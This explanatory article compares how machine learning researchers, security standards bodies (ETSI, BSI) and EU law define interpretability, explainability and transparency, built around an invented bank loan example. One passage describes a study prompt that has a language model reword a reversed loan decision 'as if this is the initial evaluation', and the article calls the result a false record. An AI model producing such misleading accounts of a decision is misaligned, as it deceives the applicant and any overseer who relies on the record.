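# Interpretability, explainability and transparency: how machine learning research, security practice and EU law define them differently

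## What can people mean when they ask for an AI system to be explained?

Interpretability, explainability and transparency are the usual words for what people want when they ask how an AI system works, why it produced a particular output, or who built it and from what. Machine learning researchers, security engineers and EU lawmakers all use these words, but there are no agreed definitions. Mittelstadt's survey chapter, *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, warns at the start that its conventions may contradict other people's.

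Some basic terms are less contentious. Most current AI systems contain a trained model, a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers in this rule, adjusting them until the rule does well on a collection of examples called the training data. An input feature is one piece of information the model receives about a case, such as a person's income. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes training data from input data. Under its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit a system's "learnable parameters" (the numbers inside it), while input data are what the system receives and uses to produce an output. Someone who asks what data a decision came from could mean either.

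A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. According to Mittelstadt, this can happen because its internals are unknown or inaccessible, or because they are visible but too complicated to understand. Trade secrecy is often the reason in the first case. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. US courts accepted the vendor's ownership of the algorithm as sufficient reason to leave it unexplained, given that the decision had a separate rationale. The second case is normal for large neural networks, which have too many layers of calculation for anyone to understand by reading them line by line.

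### The loan example

Take an invented bank. It starts each loan applicant at 500 points, adds 2 for every thousand euros of income, subtracts 3 for every thousand euros of debt and 20 for every late payment, and approves anyone who reaches 520. Suppose that the bank arrived at these numbers by fitting them to the records of earlier borrowers, so that the formula is a (very small) trained model with three input features. One applicant has an income of 32,000 euros, debts of 10,000 euros and two late payments:

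500 + (2 × 32) − (3 × 10) − (20 × 2) = 494

That is 26 points short, and the bank refuses. A language model, which has learned to write by training on large amounts of text, then drafts the refusal letter. The reason given in the letter is a short employment history.

Employment history is not in the formula, but it sounds plausible because real scoring systems often include it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), for example, uses a public credit dataset with eleven features, including years in employment.

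The formula itself is about as easy to read as a model can be. Christoph Molnar, in the *Methods Overview* of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives linear regression as the simplest example of a model that is interpretable by design, and the bank's formula has the same shape: multiply each feature by a fixed number and add up the results. So complexity is not to blame for anything unclear in the request "explain this refusal". (To the applicant it may still be a black box of Mittelstadt's first kind, if the bank keeps the formula to itself.)

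### Nine things to ask for

Somebody who wants this refusal explained could be after any of the following.

| What it is | Who would want it | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: a statement that an AI system took part in the decision | Applicants, who may have no idea | "A computer model scored your application." |
| Documentation: a general description of the system, its purpose, its data, its tests and its limits | Auditors, regulators, a bank that is thinking of buying the system | A file on the formula, with the source of the borrower records and the error rate. The applicant does not appear in it. |
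| Log: a record of what happened, made as it happened | Investigators, security staff, whoever handles the complaint | An entry with the date, the version of the formula, the inputs 32, 10 and 2, and the output 494 |
| Mechanistic account: a description of the internal computation by which the model produced the output | Developers who are looking for faults, researchers | The sum above, and the comparison with 520 |
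| Feature attribution: a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output | Developers, loan officers who review single cases | A number each for income, debt and late payments, and none for employment history |
| Training-data attribution: an estimate of how the output would change if developers removed or reweighted certain training examples | Developers who suspect bad records, people whose records the bank used | An estimate of the score under a formula fitted without, say, the borrowers from one recession year |
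| Counterfactual explanation: a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output | Applicants who mean to try again | "With no late payments, you would have got the loan." |
| Self-generated rationale: reasons that a language model writes for its own output | Users of chatbots, people who supervise them | None for the score, since the formula writes no text. If someone asks the language model why it mentioned employment, the answer is a rationale for the letter. |
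| Justification: reasons why the decision is acceptable | Applicants who dispute it, courts, the bank's own board | The bank's case for counting late payments so heavily, for drawing the line at 520, and for its right to do both |

Nine is a convenient number and has no official standing. *MetaExplainer* (2025), a system that picks an explanation to suit a user's question, draws on a catalogue of fifteen types. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gets by with six. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sorts explanations by subject: the reasons for a decision, the people responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the wider impact. Each type then has a part about the process of building and running the system and a part about the individual outcome. Under "data" the ICO puts the figures that went into one person's decision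 together with the collection and quality of the training data, so a single heading covers input data, training data and documentation of both. (The regulator is reviewing the guidance after a change in UK law in 2025.)

Even for a single credit score, Górski's list of what an explanation might contain ranges from the fact that an AI system was involved to the mathematical formulas that turned the inputs into the output. The list also includes a distinction that the table leaves out, between global explanations, which describe how a model treats everyone, and local ones, which concern one case. The main factor can differ between the two. Górski notes that income may carry half the weight in a model overall, while credit history decides a particular application.

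### Why one cannot stand in for another

An explanation can be true without being the one its reader needs. Suppose a clerk at the bank typed 10,000 euros of debt instead of 1,000. With the correct figure, the applicant scores 521 and gets the loan. The counterfactual about late payments is still true of the formula and would help someone who plans to reapply, but it gives no hint of the typing error. The incorrect debt figure appears in the log, which records the inputs.

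Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the two purposes recourse and contestability. Recourse is the ability to get a better decision next time. Contestability means giving a person enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision already made. They find that counterfactuals are well established for recourse but inefficient for exposing errors in data or computation, which is the clerk's case. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds a precondition for every kind of challenge, which is that someone must have recorded the rule, input or authority being contested.

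Justification differs most from the other kinds of explanation. An applicant can have the complete and correct sum that ends in 494 and still ask why two late payments should take 40 points off the score. Górski compares this to a judge's decision. People expect a judgment to give the facts, the law, and an argument that leads from them to the result, not a report of which neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered during the hearing. Górski wants the same for borrowers and considers numerical weights nearly useless to them.

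Huang and Grote use "justification" differently, to mean showing that it is defensible to use the model at all, across everyone it scores. The evidence is the model's track record and its fairness. A bank could justify its formula in this sense with good test results and never mention the applicant, but it would not yet have justified anything in Górski's sense. Neither usage is unusual, so anyone who reads "the bank must justify its decision" has to find out which is meant.

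### The letter

The refusal letter is an explanation in a loose sense. It is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards without changing the model. It is not a self-generated rationale, because the formula made the decision and the language model wrote about it.

It is sensible to have language models explain feature attributions, because attributions are figures such as +0.135, which mean nothing to most borrowers, and language models are good at turning figures into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how accurately they do this. They trained predictive models on four datasets about credit, employment and education and took 100 unfavourable predictions from each. For every case they computed attributions with SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect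 over all possible combinations of features. They then gave five language models the person's profile and the three largest attributions, and had each model write an explanation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of a feature's influence right 98.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. Of the errors, 86% presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. In the employment data, for instance, one to five years of work experience helped every employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

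In a case much like the bank's letter, the model that predicted school failure had no access to students' health, and the prompt included this fact. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 27.9% of its texts about students in poor health, and nearly half of its mentions presented health as affecting the outcome. The more expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, did not present health this way. A letter that blames a factor outside the formula is therefore realistic from a cheap language model, but much less likely from a better one.

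Pratama and Tseng describe one case in more detail. An applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000, and their credit model put the chance of default at 94%. According to their attributions, the size of the loan was the main reason. The small language model that wrote the explanation left this out and said the applicant's age, income and business purpose raised the risk, although the attributions showed all three lowering it. The two researchers stress that one case can't establish a failure rate. They propose simple automatic checks that every factor in the text was among those supplied, that each one points the right way, and that the largest one appears. The first of these checks would have stopped the invented bank's letter.

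Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what actually produced the output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws the usual contrast with merely plausible explanations, which sound reasonable to people. "Short employment history" is plausible but unfaithful, as anybody can see when the formula has only three features. With a large model, the answer may depend on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers have many tests of faithfulness, and one explanation can pass some and fail others.

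The bank could also replace the formula with a language model. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a model that both judges the loan and writes to the applicant, so its stated reasons are a self-generated rationale. One of the prompts tells the model that its earlier decision was wrong, asks for a new one, and instructs it to word the applicant's message "as if this is the initial evaluation". The message might give good reasons, but that instruction would deliberately make it a false record of what happened.

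### The same words for different things

Different people want different kinds of explanation from the table. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) dates the split to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hand-written rules in fields such as medicine and geology. Those programs could print a trace of every step. The traces were hard for developers to follow and mostly incomprehensible to the doctors and engineers who used the systems.

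Preece and colleagues identify four groups who want explanations today. Developers want them for testing and debugging, and theorists want to understand neural networks for their own sake. Ethicists, a group in which Preece and colleagues include lawyers and policy-makers, want assurance about fairness and accountability, and users need to decide whether to act on an output. Molnar, in the textbook's *Introduction*, mentions an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a flaw that did not lower its test scores. Examining what the model relied on would help developers find such a flaw, but a notice that AI was in use would not.

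All four groups use the same few words. A UK government report that Preece and colleagues quote found that expert witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably, and the report uses "intelligibility" instead. Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for information about how people design, test and govern a system, not about how the system works, while Preece and colleagues use it for explanations in terms of a model's inner workings. If the bank promised its applicants transparency, it could keep the promise in Mittelstadt's sense by publishing a file on how it built and tested the formula, and in the other sense by giving them the sum that ends in 494. Each of the three words covers several of the nine things in the table, so a person who asks for one of those things can receive another under the same name.

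## How do machine learning researchers use the words?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton concluded from the literature that researchers had no shared definition, even an unwritten one, and used the word for several separate ideas.

Lipton says people ask for interpretability when a model's test scores leave out something they care about. For example, one model predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was true in the hospital records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have treated them less aggressively, a problem that accuracy on past cases could not reveal.

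### Interpretability as several properties

Lipton sorts the ideas into two groups. One is transparency, in the sense of understanding how the model works. (This is not Mittelstadt's sense of the word.) Lipton's transparency has three levels:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, number and step has a meaning that a person can grasp.
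- Algorithmic transparency: researchers understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The other group is post-hoc interpretability, which means getting useful information from a finished model without necessarily finding out how it works. Lipton's examples include written explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, and similar past cases. People are interpretable only in this way, since they can give reasons for their decisions but nobody can follow the brain's calculations.

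The bank's formula from the loan example is transparent at all three levels if the bank fitted it by ordinary linear regression. But nobody can work through the sum in a linear model with thousands of features, and the numbers attached to features mean little if engineers built those features from elaborate combinations of raw data. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. Even a readable number can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the number attached to vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age and weak immunity. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense.

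Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also found little consensus, but they offered a definition: interpretability is the ability to explain, or to present in understandable terms, to a human. That leaves open what counts as an explanation, and they admit that a formal definition of explanation was still missing. They proposed to make progress by testing, at one of three levels:

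- Application-grounded evaluation: real users do their real work. Doctors, for example, make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and researchers measure how well they do.
- Human-grounded evaluation: volunteers do a simplified task. They might see an explanation and an input, and have to predict the model's output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation: no people take part. Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features the model uses.

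Counting features is easy, but it is only worth doing if earlier experiments with people have shown that fewer features make a model easier to understand. One paper can therefore call a model "more interpretable" because doctors made fewer mistakes with it, and another because it has four features instead of nine. These results may not agree. Doshi-Velez and Kim also think that some systems, such as postal code sorting, don't need interpretability, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that the system works.

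### Explanations for the user

In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned a programme on explainable AI (XAI). It ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's toolkit. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, gives the agency's definition of an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" and "transparent" because it had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a recommendation, and because it wanted to use what psychologists know about how people explain things to each other.

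DARPA's explainable AI programme had three technical strategies. Deep explanation meant changing neural networks so that they learned features people could understand, or training a second network to write explanations, much as networks write captions for pictures. Interpretable models meant techniques that learn a more structured model from the start, such as a list of rules. Model induction meant treating any model as a black box, trying inputs on it, and inferring a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way. DARPA thus counted both interpretable models and approximate copies of black boxes as routes to explainable AI.

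Gunning and Aha insist on testing explainability through experiments with users, which fits their aim, although scoring it automatically would have been convenient. In the planned trials, people were to do a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a conventional system. The evaluators could then compare how satisfied people were, how well they understood the system and did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

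Miller (2017) focuses more closely on users in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller criticises AI researchers for relying mostly on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, because the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps anyone else. According to the research surveyed, people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect to hear one or two of the many causes, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explanations are also part of a conversation, and the explainer adapts them to what the other person already seems to believe.

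On this view, the sum that ends in 494 is not yet an explanation of the refused loan. Miller calls a display of causes "causal attribution" and thinks few lay people could use one. Suppose the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her but approved a neighbour with the same income and debts. The answer is the two late payments, and the rest of the sum would only distract her from it.

Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats explainability as a synonym. Explanation is only one way to reach that understanding, so a model that is simple enough to understand without being explained is still explainable in Miller's sense.

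The social account also allows faithfulness to the model to be only one aim of an explanation among several, which many engineers would not accept. Miller points out that the explainer and the listener may have different goals, and that a designer who wants users to trust a system might do better with a less likely explanation that convinces them. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) adopts the social account for art history, where scholars arrive at meaning through dialogue.

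### Interpretable by design

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes sharply between interpretable models and explanations. Designers restrict the form of an interpretable model so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. For example, they might limit it to a few features or require that the predicted risk never falls when debts rise. Rudin doubts that a single definition of interpretability could fit every field. An explanation is usually a second model that imitates a black box. Rudin wants interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, and does not accept explanations as a replacement.

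One argument against explanations is that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. Every explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. This argument works for explanations in Rudin's sense, which are meant to stand in for the whole model, but not for everything that other researchers call an explanation. For example, "With no late payments, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the bank's formula, though it is not meant to reproduce the formula's decisions for other applicants.

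Rudin also objects that an imitation can reproduce a program's answers while relying on different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, the commercial program that predicts reoffending, and found that race mattered in the simple model. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of the output of a program that uses those two instead. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not have depended on race beyond those correlations, and that ProPublica should not have concluded that it did. Rudin therefore proposes that researchers call such models "summaries of predictions".

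Rudin also disputes the belief behind the DARPA programme that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. DARPA illustrated this belief with a graph that had no units on its axes and no data behind it. Gunning and Aha themselves call the graph "notional". In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

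This evidence comes from data with a modest number of meaningful features, and it carries over poorly to systems such as chatbots. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are possible. They add that nobody knows an interpretable design for many modern models, including large language models, so post-hoc methods are often the only option. Rudin has also proposed a rule for high-stakes decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (the 2021 review, not Molnar's textbook) restates it as requiring whoever uses a black box to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

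### Mechanistic interpretability

Rudin kept "interpretable" for models designed to be readable, but another group of researchers applied the word to large neural networks, which were not. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image models at OpenAI. At the time, interpretability research on images mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output, and other researchers had begun to doubt them. Olah wanted a different name for using the numbers inside a network to work out what its parts compute.

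In 2021 Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, as the attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", the type of network behind current language models. The work resembles turning a compiled program back into readable code. In one well-known result, a language model that has read "ABABA" predicts that "B" comes next because components of the network called induction heads search the earlier text for another "A" and use what followed it. This is a mechanistic account of one piece of the computation, but Miller would not call it an explanation, because nobody has selected it for a listener or fitted it to a question.

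The term soon came loose from this meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses:

| Sense of "mechanistic interpretability" | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, which turn inputs into outputs |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it shows causes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by a community that grew up around Olah's work and around concern about AI risk |
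| Broad cultural | All research on AI interpretability, especially of language models |

Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that requires the complete causal path from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads would not meet it, because it leaves out how the model recognises that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern.

The cultural senses describe who did the research, so the same method can count as mechanistic in one paper and not in another. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the area. Nanda classed activation patching (copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes) as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited with the technique, which used it, as non-mechanistic. Researchers in the mechanistic community also now use methods from the same family as saliency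 maps, so the original boundary no longer holds.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who study how computers handle text, had been examining the internals of language models since about 2016. When the newcomers moved from images to text, the NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering old methods without citing them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that some findings were new, such as induction heads, but see the mechanistic programme in language as a direct continuation of existing work. They think the shared label now hides a split that leads researchers to duplicate work.

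It is unclear how widely researchers have adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers adopting it, partly because it attracts students and money, whereas *Unboxing the Black Box* finds that academics have not broadly done so. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, about 19% of the explainability papers at three big machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 were about mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18% on feature attribution and saliency maps.

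### Three conventions

Researchers now follow one of three conventions. Many use interpretability and explainability as synonyms, as Miller does. Others, including Rudin, use interpretability for something built into a model and explainability for something added afterwards. A third group treats one concept as part of the other but disagrees about which is broader. Lipton includes both transparency and post-hoc explanation in interpretability, while DARPA included interpretable models in explainable AI.

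Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds the same disagreement about which word includes which. Some researchers hold that a model with transparent internals can explain its outputs by default, and others that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the other way round. Zhong then adds another pair of definitions. Interpretability is how far an observer can get a meaningful understanding of something, and explainability is the capacity to build an account and communicate it. Zhong chose the literature to cover a variety of ideas, so the review shows that these positions exist and cannot show how common they are. (Official glossaries, such as those of NIST in the United States and the international body ISO, have further definitions.)

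The conventions agree about the bank's formula. They differ about a large neural network that comes with SHAP scores, the feature attributions described in the loan example:

| Convention | The bank's formula | A large neural network with SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| The words are synonyms | Interpretable or explainable, as the writer prefers | Interpretable or explainable, as the writer prefers |
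| Interpretability is built in, explainability is added | Interpretable | Explainable, but not interpretable |
| Interpretability is the wider word | Interpretable, because people can read it | Interpretable after the fact, through its explanations |
| Explainability is the wider word | Interpretable, and so explainable | Explainable, but not interpretable |

Mechanistic interpretability fits the second convention badly. Its practitioners study finished networks that are black boxes by design, so Moshkovitz and colleagues, who follow Rudin's distinction, list it among post-hoc explainability methods. Because the field calls this work "interpretability", they had to search for that term as well to find it.

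Saphra and Wiegreffe think researchers mostly stopped distinguishing explanation from interpretation as they abandoned Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes. Moshkovitz and colleagues clearly still make the distinction, and interviews suggest that other researchers do too.

### What the surveys found

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language systems. They contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to talk, and found one more by referral. In interviews from December 2023 to September 2024, they asked each person to define explainability and interpretability and say how they differ.

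Seven of the 15 said the words were interchangeable, and the other eight saw a clear difference. Ten tied interpretability to the model's internals, and ten used explainability for accounts of an output that need not involve the internals. Since seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two people must have called the words interchangeable while also giving interpretability a distinct meaning, so they apparently saw a distinction but didn't think it mattered.

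People in industry used the terms more consistently than academics did, which would be surprising if loose usage came from not reading the literature. But the study interviewed only five or six academics. The paper's list of participants shows ten people from industry and five from universities, while its discussion of limitations gives nine and six. All fifteen participants work only on language, and most had answered an invitation to talk about explainability. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from the percentages. The interviews are good evidence that specialists differ, but not of how many are on each side.

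Moshkovitz and colleagues selected papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 whose abstracts contained "explainable", "interpretable" or the corresponding nouns. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers that were not mainly about explaining machine learning models, and then to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 617. Based on the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% contained a formal definition of an explainability objective. Only 2% were about data attribution, which includes the training-data attribution defined earlier.

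The 11% is the share of papers that formally defined, in mathematical terms, what their explanations were supposed to achieve. A paper could do this without defining "interpretability", and a paper that defined the word clearly in ordinary prose might still not be counted. The figure therefore doesn't show how often researchers leave the words undefined.

The accuracy of the answers is also uncertain. The researchers checked 25 of the more than 12,000 paper-question pairs by hand and agreed with Gemini on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. If Gemini's mistakes were spread evenly across the questions, its mistakes about formal definitions could be as numerous as the formal definitions it reported. The 77% figure for new methods is much more reliable, because errors at that rate would still leave new methods in a clear majority.

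### Whether researchers lose anything

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, do not see the vagueness as a problem. They accept that there is no consensus on exact definitions but say that nobody disputes the rough ones. They call a model interpretable if people can see how its inputs lead to its outputs or follow the way it works. They define explainability as the ability of a model, or of a substitute for it, to describe the basis for the model's decisions, for example as rules or answers to questions. They then say they will use the two words interchangeably, as most of the literature does. The ten interviewees who tied interpretability to a model's internals meant much the same thing by it.

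Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether researchers should worry about a standard of interpretability that amounts to "you'll know it when you see it", and answer "yes and no". The rough notions of interpretability seem reasonable to people, and people are the right judges of what they can understand. But researchers can't use these notions to determine whether one interpretable model is more interpretable than another, or whether a result in medicine will hold in credit scoring.

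People who use explainability methods seem to find them reasonably helpful. In a separate survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of 34 researchers and practitioners said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly in a recent project. However, people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and earlier research has found people enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Fifteen of the 34 also said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so some of the satisfied users may not have noticed errors.

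Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the argument that definitions can wait because useful methods came before theory in deep learning. They reply that deep learning researchers had test scores that showed whether a new method was better, while explainability researchers have nothing comparable. This is a good reason to want clear goals and tests, but a weaker reason to want agreement on vocabulary, since two researchers can run the same test while one calls its subject interpretability and the other explainability.

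Loose wording probably does little harm within a research paper, because a reader who sees "interpretability" in the title and SHAP in the methods section knows what the researchers did. It is more likely to harm people who have only the word to rely on, such as newcomers and clients. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees from industry listed ambiguous terminology among their difficulties, along with computing costs, poorly maintained software and unclear regulations, and most of the 15 wanted common definitions. Neither study tested whether anyone had chosen the wrong method because of ambiguous terminology.

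## What do security engineers mean by transparency and explainability?

Security engineers often encounter the terms "transparency" and "explainability" in standards and checklists, where a company has to show an auditor that its AI system is transparent or explainable. The auditor can rely only on the requirement and its guidance to judge this. Security bodies define the terms in several ways, and the evidence that would satisfy their definitions ranges from a log entry to a supplier's address.

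### Accounting for an action

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) is a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation, for people who design and build AI platforms. It defines explicability as the "property of an action to be able to be accounted for or understood", and transparency as being open to inspection "with no hidden properties". ETSI treats "explicability" and "explainability" as interchangeable, but prefers "explicability" because it considers "explainability" less common in British English.

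However, the same list of terms includes a different definition of explainability, from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. Under that definition, an AI system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand. In the loan example, a log entry showing which of the bank's programs refused the applicant, when, and on what data would largely account for the refusal, but it would not show which factor mattered most.

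ETSI also notes that "transparent" has nearly the opposite meaning elsewhere in computing, where a transparent process is one that users do not notice, such as a phone encrypting messages in the background. In that sense, a bank would be running its scoring model transparently if applicants never found out that it had one. ETSI rejects this meaning for AI and uses the word to mean that no part is hidden. However, its requirements are not meant to override intellectual property, so a bank might still be able to keep its formula secret.

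According to ETSI, one purpose of explicability is to prevent an AI component from denying that it took part in an action or received another component's output. This is close to what security engineers call non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that a party to an exchange cannot credibly deny its part later. For example, a digital signature on a contract is evidence that a particular person signed it. With AI components, a denial would usually come from the software's suppliers or operators, and a reliable record would prevent it. ETSI avoids the term "non-repudiation" because it wants the evidence to explain actions, not to settle disputes.

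In the case of the bank's refusal letter, a tamper-proof log could prove that a particular version of the language model wrote the sentence about a short employment history, and what information it was given. The bank could not then claim that a clerk wrote it. But the log would not show why the model cited employment history, which was not in the formula.

### ETSI's three kinds of evidence

ETSI divides its requirements into three parts:

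| Part | Evidence | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Static explicability | Documents that a lay person can follow: the system's purpose, its data sources and their roles, how the designers verify that the sources are authentic, and who is liable | A file on the formula and the old borrower records |
| Run-time explicability | A log of selected events, with enough detail to identify what triggered them, plus published accuracy figures | The entry with the inputs 32, 10 and 2 and the output 494 |
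| Data transparency | Proof that nobody tampered with the data, and evidence of where they came from | A check that the borrower records are the ones the supplier sent |

The static part is mostly ordinary documentation. ETSI's example is a garden camera that recognises animals at night. A lay person should be able to understand that the designers trained it on labelled pictures of cats, dogs, foxes and badgers, and could test it by getting a dog to walk past. The documentation must also explain the purpose of each data source, and ETSI strongly recommends describing how the designers checked the data for quality and bias.

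ETSI expects this to expose a recruitment system designed to filter candidates by a personal characteristic. It might, if the designers describe the system's purpose honestly. But a system can also learn a bias from old hiring records without anyone intending it, and a truthful statement of purpose would not mention that bias. Someone would have to find it by testing the system or examining what it relies on.

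Run-time explicability is a service that runs alongside the AI system and collects "irrefutable evidence" about the purpose of an action and the data behind it. ETSI recommends that each log entry include the time, the software versions, the hardware, the data involved and that data's supply chain. Since recording every decision in detail could overload a fast system, designers can choose which events to log, as long as they document the choice.

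ETSI says the goal is to make the rationale for a decision clear, but its template for run-time explicability has no space for a rationale. Apart from the static documents, the template asks for:

- how the developers process data between collecting and curating them
- what metrics determine changes in the learning or weighting of data
- which events the system logs
- what level of performance it should reach
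- who is liable.

The bank could fill in all of this without telling anyone that two late payments cost the applicant 40 points. ETSI does recommend making clear where a system reasons, and on what data and algorithm. It also mentions explainable AI methods from research, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an image classifier's output back through the network to the parts of the picture that contributed most. But it presents these methods as a complement and does not require any of them. (It also describes DARPA's explainable AI programme as unfinished, although that programme ended in 2021.)

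Data transparency is about provenance. Whoever receives data should be able to tell whether a third party altered them on the way. A common method is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. The recipient should also be able to do at least one of the following: identify the source, verify who is liable for it, or verify that it has the right to share the data. The last check is meant to keep out unlawfully obtained data, such as material that infringes copyright.

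None of these checks shows that the data are correct. When the clerk typed 10,000 euros of debt instead of 1,000, the hash would still match, because nobody changed the figure after the clerk entered it. If the log recorded where the figure came from, an investigator could trace it to the clerk and compare it with the applicant's papers.

### Information about the supplier

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) defines transparency broadly. *Transparency of AI Systems*, by Müller, Lazar and Heck, gives the office's definition: transparency means supplying information about an AI system's whole life cycle and about its ecosystem. The life cycle runs from planning to decommissioning. The ecosystem covers the whole supply chain, the development process, and facts about the provider such as its location and contact details.

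These facts matter because a buyer may be able to judge a system partly by who made it and where. A provider outside the EU, for example, may work under different standards of data protection and IT security. Developers also build many products on existing models. These products can inherit a model's security flaws, and their developers may not find out unless the model's provider tells them.

The definition does not specify which facts people should get. Müller and colleagues want information that lets each group assess a system for its own purposes, and the groups include people whom the system affects without their ever using it. They kept the wording general so that it would not go out of date as the technology changed. The cost is that an auditor could not tell from the definition alone whether a particular file is complete. Nor does it require an explanation of any single output. (The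 BSI discusses the limits of explanation methods in a separate paper.)

ETSI defines transparency as hiding nothing, while the BSI defines it as giving people the information they need. A provider could therefore withhold a great deal of other information and be transparent by the BSI's definition but not by ETSI's.

### When disclosure helps attackers

Müller and colleagues call transparency a double-edged sword. An attacker can use details of a system's architecture to find new ways to attack it, and a list of its known weaknesses to decide where to start. The bank has the same problem on a small scale. If it published its formula, the applicant with 494 points could work out that overstating her income by 13,000 euros would raise her score to exactly 520.

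Müller and colleagues propose a need-to-know rule, under which providers should disclose as much as each use requires and no more, especially when the information is critical to safety. This is sensible, but it leaves open who decides what an applicant or a customer needs to know. If the provider decides, it can cite security when it actually wants to avoid embarrassment. Müller and colleagues worry about a related abuse they call pseudo-transparency, where a company markets an opaque system as transparent. They suggest an official label with criteria that outsiders can verify.

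ETSI is more optimistic about openness. It appeals to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. ETSI wants designers to build AI systems that are open and secure in the same way, and thinks the assessors of a high-risk system could reasonably expect to see everything. It concedes that methods for protecting an open model from theft are still under development.

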